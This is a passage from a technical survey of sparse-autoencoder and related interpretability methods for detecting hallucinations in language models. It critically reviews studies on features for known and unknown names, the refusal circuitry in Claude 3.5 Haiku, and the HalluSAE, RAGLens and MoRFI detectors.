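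Asking many different questions reduces the reliance on any one answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes/no decision, they assumed

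log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b are constants for each prompt. They estimated z from one group of prompts and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, while for weaker models they were much less accurate.

This approach needs no truth labels, so it could help divide a model's errors into misconceptions, guesses and answers that go against the model's belief. A researcher could then report what share of each kind a feature detects. But most public sparse autoencoders are for fairly small models, and a single number may describe those models' answers less well. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change while it reasons, so a label collected in a separate conversation may not match what the model represented at the token where the feature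 was active.

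## Features for known names, unknown names and uncertainty

Many of a model's guesses are about people, places or works that rarely appear in its training data. A feature that is active on unfamiliar names could therefore help predict an error before the model writes anything. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such features in three open models. Their procedure is a useful template because it identifies a single feature from labelled names in a few clear steps, and other researchers have since tested the features they found. The procedure measures whether a model recognises the name in a question, but a model can still give a wrong answer about a name it recognises.

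### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with several facts about each. These included players' birthplaces, birth dates and teams, and six kinds of fact about films, such as director and genre. They then had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and used approximate string matching to check whether each completion was right.

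The researchers counted names with at least two right answers as known and those with none as unknown, and dropped the rest. They used 50% of the remaining names to choose features, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

Dropping the middle cases gives cleaner labels but makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary use. The rule is also easier to pass for some types of name than for others. If a model guesses each fact correctly 10% of the time, it will get at least two right for 3% of unfamiliar players, who have three facts each, but for 11% of unfamiliar films, which have six. Asking for the same number of facts about every name would avoid this.

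### Choosing a feature by its worst score

The next step is to run the model on each name and record which sparse autoencoder features are active at the name's last token. The *separation score* of a feature for unknown names is

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 60 of 100 unknown players and 5 of 100 known ones scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. For features that detect known names, the subtraction is reversed. The score doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. A score of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, by the formula given earlier for yes/no detectors.

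A feature could score well on players because it responds to something about sport. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for each of the four types, took the lowest of the four, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Three invented features show what each rule does:

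| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest | Active on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 6% |

Ranking the features by their average score would select A, which is nearly useless on songs. Ranking them by their lowest score would select C, but C is active on so much ordinary text that it probably responds to something broader than names, such as rare words. The filter excludes C, so B is selected.

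In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The search selected a known-name feature at layer 13 and an unknown-name feature at layer 15. A small change to a name can affect which feature is active. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

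In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the measurement on 800 names from the test split, using the chat version of the model. The known-name feature averaged an AUROC of 0.87 across the four types, and the unknown-name feature averaged 0.75. The separation therefore carries over from the base model to the chat model, although the unknown-name feature is a fairly weak detector.

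### New songs and predictable tokens

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These titles should be unfamiliar to the models, so the check does not depend on how the dataset's names were sorted.

| Model | New songs on which the unknown-name feature is active | New songs on which the known-name feature is active |
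|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown-name feature misses almost half of the songs. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because song titles often consist of ordinary words and a new song may share its title with an old one.

Ferrando and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the features, which is that they track how predictable a token is. For example, "Jordan" is easier to predict after "Michael" than the last part of an obscure name is. They ran the models on ordinary web text and correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.07, which they considered negligible.

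However, a feature that is rarely active cannot correlate strongly with anything. If a feature is active on a share f of tokens, and those tokens are d standard deviations more predictable than the rest, the correlation is roughly

r ≈ d × √(f(1 − f))

The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so the square root is about 0.077. Its correlation is 0.067, so d is almost 0.9, a large difference. The unknown-name feature in the same model has a correlation of zero, so predictability seems an unlikely explanation there. A direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally probable.

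### Steering refusals and attention

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of them. Adding the direction of the unknown-name feature, at the name's last token and the tokens that close the user's message, made it decline nearly all of them. Adding the directions of ten random features at the same strength had no comparable effect. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, the model refused much less often.

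The known-name feature had less influence. Strengthening it slightly reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, though, strengthening it led Gemma to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player the model would otherwise have declined to discuss.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In later layers, certain *attention heads*, the parts of a model that copy information from one token to another, move facts about a name to the end of the sentence. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for well-known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it.

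To check the attention effect, the researchers compared it with the effect of ten random features on 100 prompts. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The next-best unknown-name feature in the 9B model lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features.

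### Smaller pushes have little effect on refusals

Che and Li repeated the refusal experiment with 400 questions, using a language model to judge the replies and checking its labels against human ones. Steering raised the share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33% to 79%. The steered share would have been 92% with Ferrando and colleagues' string matching, which can overcount refusals because a stock phrase about lacking access to information can appear in a reply that goes on to answer the question.

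The steering was also very strong. Without it, the unknown-name feature's score before the activation threshold had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7 on a separate set of 400 questions. The published steering raised the typical score to about 118. Che and Li used these 400 questions to compare smaller and larger changes, setting the feature to a chosen value at the name's last token only:

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions declined |
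|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

The change from 37.0% to 38.5% could be due to chance. Che and Li then swapped the feature's natural values between the questions in 148 matched pairs, each with one question about a known name and one about an unknown name. The model declined questions about unknown names 28 percentage points more often than questions about known names. Giving the known-name questions their partners' feature values reproduced only 12% of that gap, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

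The known-name feature failed a similar test. Gemma answered questions more accurately when they used something's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used its rare alias, such as "BFP4F". The feature also activated more strongly on common names. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain in accuracy, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

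The token therefore carries information that affects the answer, but most of it lies outside the single feature. Che and Li found further evidence for this using a direction in the same model, computed from the difference between the average activations of known and unknown names. Replacing unknown names' values along this direction with those of known names removed 61% of the gap in refusals. The two published features are better evidence that the model represents familiarity than that these features determine whether it answers.

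### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. It used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that also describes the model's activity with a few active features out of a very large set, in this case 30 million. An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads, whereas this transcoder uses the vector to predict what the neurons in a layer and the layers after it will compute. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another.

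When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku outputs an apology for finding no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found two competing pathways behind this reply. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from features active on almost any chat-format prompt, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal.

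If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. Activating the known-answer features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical".

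A name the model only partly knows can lead it to answer when it should refuse. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. They seem to have blocked the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. It then made a plausible guess from his field. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model refused. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, without any intervention, and none of the known-answer features were active for him.

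This explanation of how recognition can cause a hallucination rests on a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present successful cases. Some of their predictions also failed. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the process.

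### Results from other models

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used transcoders and found no default refusal in the base version of Gemma, as expected before chat training. Boosting 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin made "basketball" the model's top prediction for Batkin. Those features may well include some for basketball, so the experiment may have transferred a fact about Jordan instead of a general signal that a name is familiar. Removing the 106 features that were active for all three famous names but not for invented ones had less effect than removing 535 random features. The random set was five times as large, which weakens the comparison.

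Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that the chat model Qwen3-1.7B usually attempts an answer. It refused none of the obscure questions about events before its training cutoff and got two thirds of them wrong. All 147 of its refusals came on questions about later events, nearly all of which named a year. Whether the model refuses seems to depend more on the date than on whether it knows the answer.

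Kazei found no single feature that marked invented answers, and suggests that the model produces them when it tries to answer as usual but lacks the fact. Kazei easily found a feature for the opening words of a refusal. Strengthening it changed the most probable first word to a refusal opening for all 30 wrong answers tested. But when Kazei pushed the model towards refusal and let it finish, only about a third of the replies were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the opening words of a refusal worked equally well. Scoring only the first words would therefore greatly overstate the effect of steering in this model.

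A feature can also detect unfamiliar names without affecting refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. One SAE feature at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented items and none of the real ones, a separation score of 0.88. Amplifying the feature by a factor of up to 50 did not change the model's refusals.

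The separation score is so high partly because the data is easy. The length of the name's input vector, before the model has processed it, separated the two groups with 83% accuracy. Invented names are often unusual strings of letters, so a feature could do well by responding to spelling. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown names are real, so they are harder to tell from known names by spelling.

Galeone and colleagues also report that the direction for detecting invented names is almost perpendicular to the direction for producing refusals, with a cosine of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. They built both from the output weights of hand-picked words, some of which they used in both directions. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If the weights for different words were unrelated and equally long, these shared words alone would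 give a cosine of 0.11. The failed amplification is therefore better evidence than the angle.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, and, as in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. Steering with that feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Removing 200 features clearly made its answers about known names worse. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and right ones fell from 8% to none. A starting accuracy of 8% is odd for names that were supposed to be known, so these percentages may reflect the questions as much as the features.

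Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, built a separate dataset of unknown names and report directions that change how often a model invents facts. These studies have generally supported the finding that activations distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. The effect of changing a single feature varies with the model, the feature and the size of the change.

### Recognising a name and getting the answer right

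Models make more errors about unfamiliar names, so a detector of unfamiliar names can look like a detector of false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 factual questions and divided the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question. To measure this, the study blocked the model's attention to the name and recorded how much its predictions changed. It labeled an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

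A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is making an associated error. The two names appear together many times in its training data, and it retrieves "Chicago" much as it would retrieve a fact. For a little-known person, the model may instead make an unassociated error, picking a city that hardly depends on the name. Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69.

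Now imagine a feature that is active on every unassociated error and on nothing else. It contains no information about whether a retrieved fact is right, yet its AUROC for all wrong answers would be high:

| Questions | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | AUROC of the imagined feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% | 0.92 |
| About the least popular names | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.99 |
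| About the most popular names | 52% | 14% | 34% | 0.85 |

The study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Even among the most popular names, unassociated errors are common enough to give the imagined feature an AUROC of 0.85. It would miss 29% of the errors in that group, including the one about Obama. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will often see the errors it misses.

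The same difference appeared when the researchers trained the model to decline only the questions it would get wrong. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, compared with 33% of those that led to associated ones. A feature that recognises names is useful as a warning, but a test of whether it detects truth should include right and wrong answers about the same familiar names.

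### Searching for uncertainty before an answer

Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search that labeled each of the model's answers as correct or incorrect. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2B (an older model than Gemma 2 2B) and with Gemma 2 9B. After removing refusals, they read the features at a token just before the answer, where the chat format marks the start of the model's turn.

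Uncertainty may vary by degree, so they compared how strongly each feature was active instead of how often. The measure was the *t-statistic*, the difference between two averages relative to the variation in the data. Written so that a positive value means more activity before wrong answers, it is

t = (m_wrong − m_right) / √(v_wrong/n_wrong + v_right/n_right)

where m is the average activation, v is the variance and n is the number of answers. As in the search for name features, they computed the score for each type of name and chose the feature with the highest minimum. Other studies choose features by *logit attribution*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the score of an output word.

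The t-statistic works for ranking features on the same data, but its size does not show how well a feature detects errors, because it also grows with the number of answers. Suppose a feature's average activation is 3 before wrong answers and 2 before right ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With 50 answers in each group, t is 2.5, and with 200 it is 5. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.64 in both cases.

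Ferrando and colleagues used training data to choose the best feature at layer 13 of Gemma 2B, which then had an AUROC of 0.73 on separate test data. Testing on separate data guards against choosing a feature that scored well by luck. The result covers only films, cities and songs, because the model refused almost every question about players. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition the police have not disclosed. This supports the name "uncertainty", although such passages describe what people do not know or have not revealed, rather than gaps in the model's own knowledge.

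This feature is read before the model answers, so, like the question-only detectors described earlier, it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Part of the 0.73 AUROC may also come from the dataset's many unfamiliar names. Recomputing the AUROC on only the questions about known names would show how much of it remains when the model recognises the subject.

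## Hallucination detectors built from many features

The uncertainty feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73 on its own. Detectors that combine many features can score much higher, even if each feature is weak. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of the tokens in hallucinated answers and 0.1% of the tokens in correct ones. If each answer is 100 tokens long, the feature is active at least once in 18% of hallucinated answers and 9.5% of correct ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.54. A detector that counts how many of 100 such features are active in each answer would average 18 for hallucinated answers and 9.5 for correct ones, and its AUROC would be 0.96 if the features were independent. Real features are often active in the same answers, so the gain is smaller.

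### The common recipe

Researchers build most of these detectors in the same way. They choose which layers and tokens to read, then pool each feature's activations into one value per answer. They rank the features by how well they predict the label, keep the best ones, and train a small classifier, often a logistic regression, with a weight for each. They then set the cutoff on answers not used in training and measure performance on a third set.

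The pooling method can determine whether the detector misses an error. If a feature has an activation of 8 on one wrong date in a 100-token answer and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is 8, the average is 0.08 and the value at the last token is probably 0. The maximum keeps the signal, but it also grows with answer length. A feature that is active at random on 0.5% of tokens is active somewhere in 10% of 20-token answers and 63% of 200-token answers. If hallucinated answers are longer, this feature will seem to detect them.

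Features that match the labels by chance are a bigger problem when a detector combines many of them. On a set of 360 answers, the best of 100,000 features with no relation to the label would have an AUROC of about 0.63. Adding up the best 100 could give about 0.99 on the same answers. Researchers must therefore exclude the test answers from both the feature ranking and the classifier's training.

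### HalluSAE's answers and labels

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for Gemma 2 9B using Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,072 features at each of the model's 42 layers. They trained it on answers to HaluEval questions and tested it on other HaluEval answers and on TriviaQA. The HaluEval set had 1,800 answers, half of them hallucinated, with equal numbers of numerical errors and wrong names. The TriviaQA set had 4,000, also half hallucinated.

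GPT-4o labelled the answers, and people reviewed its labels. It was instructed to check each answer against both the reference answer and a background text, so the labels combine whether an answer is correct with whether a source supports it. It was also instructed to mark irrelevant or incomplete replies as incorrect, so any refusals were probably labelled as hallucinations.

The labelled answers were probably Gemma's own, although the paper doesn't describe how Chen and colleagues generated them. The labelling instructions have a slot named "gemma_response", and TriviaQA supplies no wrong answers. HaluEval does include wrong answers, written by ChatGPT, which Chen and colleagues could have used. But the answers in their HaluEval set average 4.9 tokens, while an even mix of HaluEval's prepared answers would average about 40 characters, or roughly twice as many tokens. They might still have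 selected short prepared answers when they balanced the set for length.

### Choosing layers by distance from correct answers

To choose layers, Chen and colleagues measured how far each answer's features were from those of a typical correct answer. At each layer they computed

E(x) = ‖f(x) − μ‖²

where f(x) is the list of SAE activations and μ is its average over the correct answers. They call E a "potential energy" and describe hallucination as a phase transition, but the quantity is simply a squared distance. They then subtracted the average distance of correct answers from that of hallucinated ones to get a gap, ΔE, for each layer.

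Chen and colleagues' rule starts the range at the first of three consecutive layers in which the gap grows, and ends it where the gap is largest. In Gemma 2 9B this gave layers 23 to 35, over which the gap rose from 5,862 to 121,245. When they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the data, the range always included layers 25 to 35.

A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a layer separates the two groups well. If μ_H is the average for hallucinated answers, and V_H and V_C are the total variances of the hallucinated and correct answers, then

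ΔE = ‖μ_H − μ‖² + V_H − V_C

The gap therefore grows if hallucinated answers are more varied, even if the two averages are identical. It also grows with the scale of the activations, which usually get larger in later layers. Doubling every activation in a layer quadruples the gap without making the groups easier to tell apart.

The choice of layers moderately affected the final detector's performance. With 100 features from layers 23 to 35, the AUROC was 0.93 on HaluEval and 0.80 on TriviaQA. Features from the first 13 layers gave 0.81 and 0.73, and those from the last 13 gave 0.88 and 0.78. Using 420 features from all 42 layers gave 0.91 and 0.79, so skipping the distance calculation would have lowered the AUROC only slightly, though reading every layer takes more computation.

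### Contrastive logit attribution

The 13 chosen layers contain about 1.7 million features. Chen and colleagues ranked them by how much each one favours the wrong answer over the right one. A language model scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of its final residual stream vector with that token's output weights, u. This score is the token's *logit*. A feature with activation f and direction d adds f times d to the residual stream, so its contribution to the difference between the two scores is

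C = f × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

A small example shows why the subtraction helps. If the output weights are (2, 1) for the wrong token and (2, −1) for the correct one, their difference is (0, 2).

| Feature | Activation f | Direction d | Added to the wrong token's score | Added to the correct token's score | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
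| C | 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.2 | 6 | −4.8 |

Feature A might be active whenever the next token should be a year. It adds more to the wrong token's score than the other two features do, but it adds just as much to the correct token's score, so its contrast is zero. Feature B raises the wrong token's score more than the correct token's, and feature C does the reverse. Chen and colleagues ranked features by the average size of the contrast over the training data, which would put feature C first. Ranking by size is reasonable for a detector, since the classifier can give a feature like C a negative weight, but it means that the selected features do not all promote hallucination.

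The subtraction raised the AUROC on HaluEval to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for ranking by the wrong token alone and 0.87 for the correct token alone.

Applying the formula to real answers requires choosing which tokens to compare. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "1993" and "1989" first differ at the third token, and comparing their first tokens would give every feature a contrast of zero. The formula also covers only a feature's direct path to the output, so it omits any effect that a feature at layer 23 has through the 18 layers above it.

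Chen and colleagues call the selected features causal based only on attribution. They did not change any feature while the model was running to see whether its answer changed. A large C shows that a feature's direction points towards the wrong token, which could be true of any feature that represents that token. One of their examples, a layer 27 feature linked to wrong answers of "1993", may represent the year 1993, in which case it would also be active when 1993 is the right answer.

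They present this feature and three others as evidence that the detector is interpretable, because at least nine of the ten answers on which each was most active were hallucinations. But they chose these four from the top 50 partly for their high hallucination rates, so those rates are weak evidence about the other features.

### HalluSAE's results

The last step is a logistic regression on 100 features, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Chen and colleagues compared it with eight other detectors:

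| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Entropy | uncertainty about the answer's words | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | variation in meaning across sampled answers | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Lexical similarity | shared wording across sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT | agreement among sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | attention at one layer | 0.61 | 0.62 |
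| MHAD | attention heads in four layers | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | linear probe on layer 35 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| HaloScope | small neural network on six layers | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HalluSAE | 100 SAE features from 13 layers | 0.929 | 0.804 |

Only the last three methods were trained on labelled HaluEval answers, which probably explains much of their lead on that dataset. Of these three, HalluSAE could draw on the most layers, 13, while the version of SAPLMA tested here is a linear probe on one layer instead of Azaria and Mitchell's network. Comparing HalluSAE with a linear probe on the same 13 layers would show how much the SAE features contribute, but the table does not include one. The next section covers an independent audit of HalluSAE.

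On TriviaQA, HalluSAE beat HaloScope by only 0.015. With 2,000 answers in each class, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 0.014, so the lead could be due to chance. The lead on HaluEval is unlikely to be due to chance, even though its test set is much smaller.

The paper also reports different results for what appears to be the same detector. The detector's accuracy on HaluEval is 82.8% in the main comparison and 85.6% in the comparison of ranking methods. On TriviaQA, its accuracy is 76.2% in the first and 78.3% in the second, and its AUROC is 0.804 in the main results but 0.840 in an appendix. The paper gives the size of the HaluEval test set as 360 answers in some places and 270 in another. The exact accuracy in the main table, 82.81%, isn't possible for a single run on either 360 or 270 answers, though it could be an average over several runs. The gaps between the reported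 results are as large as some of the differences between methods, so the experiments need to be rerun with one fixed split.

Chen and colleagues aim to flag a hallucination before the model finishes its answer, but they do not say which token they read the features from. The detector may therefore be classifying only the question.

### Detecting answers that a source does not support

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces RAGLens, a detector for answers that contradict or go beyond those documents. Its labels show whether the supplied text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

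RAGLens takes the maximum value of each feature at one layer over all tokens of the answer. It ranks features by *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike AUROC, mutual information can detect a relationship that changes direction. Suppose a feature is 3 on every supported answer, 0 on half of the unsupported answers and 6 on the other half. Its AUROC is 0.5, but its value determines the label, so with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum possible.

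A logistic regression could not use this feature on its own, because it gives each feature a single weight. Xiong and colleagues therefore used a *generalized additive model*, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log-odds of hallucination = β + g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + g₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

Here z₁ is the maximum activation of the first selected feature and g₁ is its curve. The curve for the feature above would be high at 0 and 6 and low at 3. Because the model only adds the curves together, a user can see how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

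To find out which steps mattered, Xiong and colleagues tested simpler versions on the three tasks in RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers written by language models and checked by people. The AUROCs for Llama 2 7B were:

| Version | Summaries | Question answering | Text from data tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, 1,000 features, additive model | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Maximum, all features, logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
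| Maximum, 1,000 features, logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Maximum, 1,000 features, additive model | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Taking the maximum and using the additive model both helped on all three tasks. Some of the benefit of taking the maximum may come from answer length. If the label covers the whole answer, a longer answer has more chances to contain an unsupported claim, and its maximum activations also tend to be higher. None of the roughly 20 other detectors in the comparison used only answer length.

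The main results also include Dolly, a smaller set of answers based on accurate documents. Dolly had no separate training data, so Xiong and colleagues trained on one half of its test set and tested on the other, then swapped the halves.

| Model that wrote the answers | Dataset | AUROC, RAGLens | AUROC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 (ReDeEP) |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 (ReDeEP) |
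| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.850 (ITI) |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 (ReDeEP) |

ReDeEP, ITI and SAPLMA also use the model's internal activity. SAPLMA scored between 0.65 and 0.80. RAGLens scored highest in every case, though its lead was small on Dolly with the larger model.

Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with entries of the residual stream and kept everything else the same. With many entries, the results were about as good, so these scores do not show that SAE features contain more information than the raw activations. The SAE's advantage was that it concentrated the signal in fewer numbers, so the results from raw activations got worse faster as the number of inputs fell, especially on datasets with a single task.

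Sparsity may even have removed some useful information. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the features' raw scores before the activation function worked better than the final activations. On TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, balanced accuracy was 69% with the raw scores and 56% with the final activations. A feature whose final activation is zero can still have a raw score that helps predict the label.

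A detector trained on varied data also worked better on other datasets. When trained on all of RAGTruth, the Llama 2 7B version had an AUROC of 0.80 on AggreFact, a set of news summaries by older models, compared with 0.83 when trained on AggreFact itself. The version trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth.

### What the RAGLens features respond to

Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5 describe each of the most useful features from 24 examples. Feature 22790 in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to mark unsupported numbers and times. For example, it was active on the phrase "at the age of" when the source gave no age. To test the description, they had GPT-5 use it to predict the feature's activation on 24 new examples. The predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real activations, though with so few examples the true correlation could be between about 0.4 and 0.85.

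Xiong and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they edited the source article and kept the summary fixed. Another feature, number 37877, was active on a summary claiming that a military medal was available again from January 1, 2021, although the article gave no year. The activation fell when they added 2021 to the article but stayed high when they added 2023 instead.

In a second example, an answer about making candy gave 245 to 250 degrees Fahrenheit as the temperature of the "soft ball" stage, but the source gave that range for the "firm ball" stage. The feature was active on these numbers. Its activation fell when the researchers edited the source to support the answer, although the edit did not make the answer true. It also fell when they removed the source. The feature therefore seems to depend on a mismatch between the answer and a supplied text, which is what the RAGTruth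 labels record. The method separates support from truth, and although these are individual cases, it would work just as well on hundreds of answers.

Xiong and colleagues also changed feature 22790 while the model was writing. After "at the age", the model wrote "of 25" with the feature set to 0, "of 30" with it set to −20, and "of an unspecified age" with it set to 20. So strengthening a feature that predicts hallucination made the model more cautious, which means that a feature's weight in a detector does not show which way to steer it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that it may be about to invent a detail. Steering can't prevent an error if the feature becomes active only after the wrong word has appeared.

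The explanations can also help a model correct its own answers, though most of the hallucinations remained when Xiong and colleagues tested this. They used RAGLens to give Llama 2 7B feedback on 450 of its answers, and had people check 45 of them. Of those 45, 32 originally contained a hallucination. This fell to 28 when the feedback only flagged the answer as containing hallucinations, and to 25 when it also pointed out the suspect words. GPT-4o judged all 450 answers and found a smaller improvement, from 38% with hallucinations to 36% with the first kind of feedback and 34% with the second.

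### Features that change during fine-tuning

Detectors like these start with labels on individual answers. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) instead looks for features that change as a model becomes less accurate. Earlier research had found that models hallucinate more after fine-tuning on facts they did not already know, and MoRFI is designed to find features involved in that increase.

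The researchers used questions about places, people and works, such as "Which country was Moxie created in?" They asked each base model every question many times and classed a question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly. They built seven training sets of equal size in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the questions were unknown. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on each set, for up to 50 passes through the data. They counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination.

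For each copy, Dimakopoulos and colleagues averaged the activation of every SAE feature at the middle layer. They kept features whose average rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. Two invented features show the idea:

| Feature | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | Total change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
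| B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.32 |

MoRFI ranks A above B because A follows the trend throughout, whereas comparing only the first and last copies would rank B higher because its total change is larger. A feature also had to be among the 1,000 with the largest change in each of 1,000 random resamples of the questions. Between 160 and 713 features passed in each direction.

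Next, the researchers steered with each of these features in the copy trained only on unknown facts. They tried both adding and subtracting its direction, kept those that raised accuracy, and tuned the strength of the best 40. The best single feature in each model recovered part of the lost accuracy:

| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Unknown facts, with steering | Share of the loss recovered |
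|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
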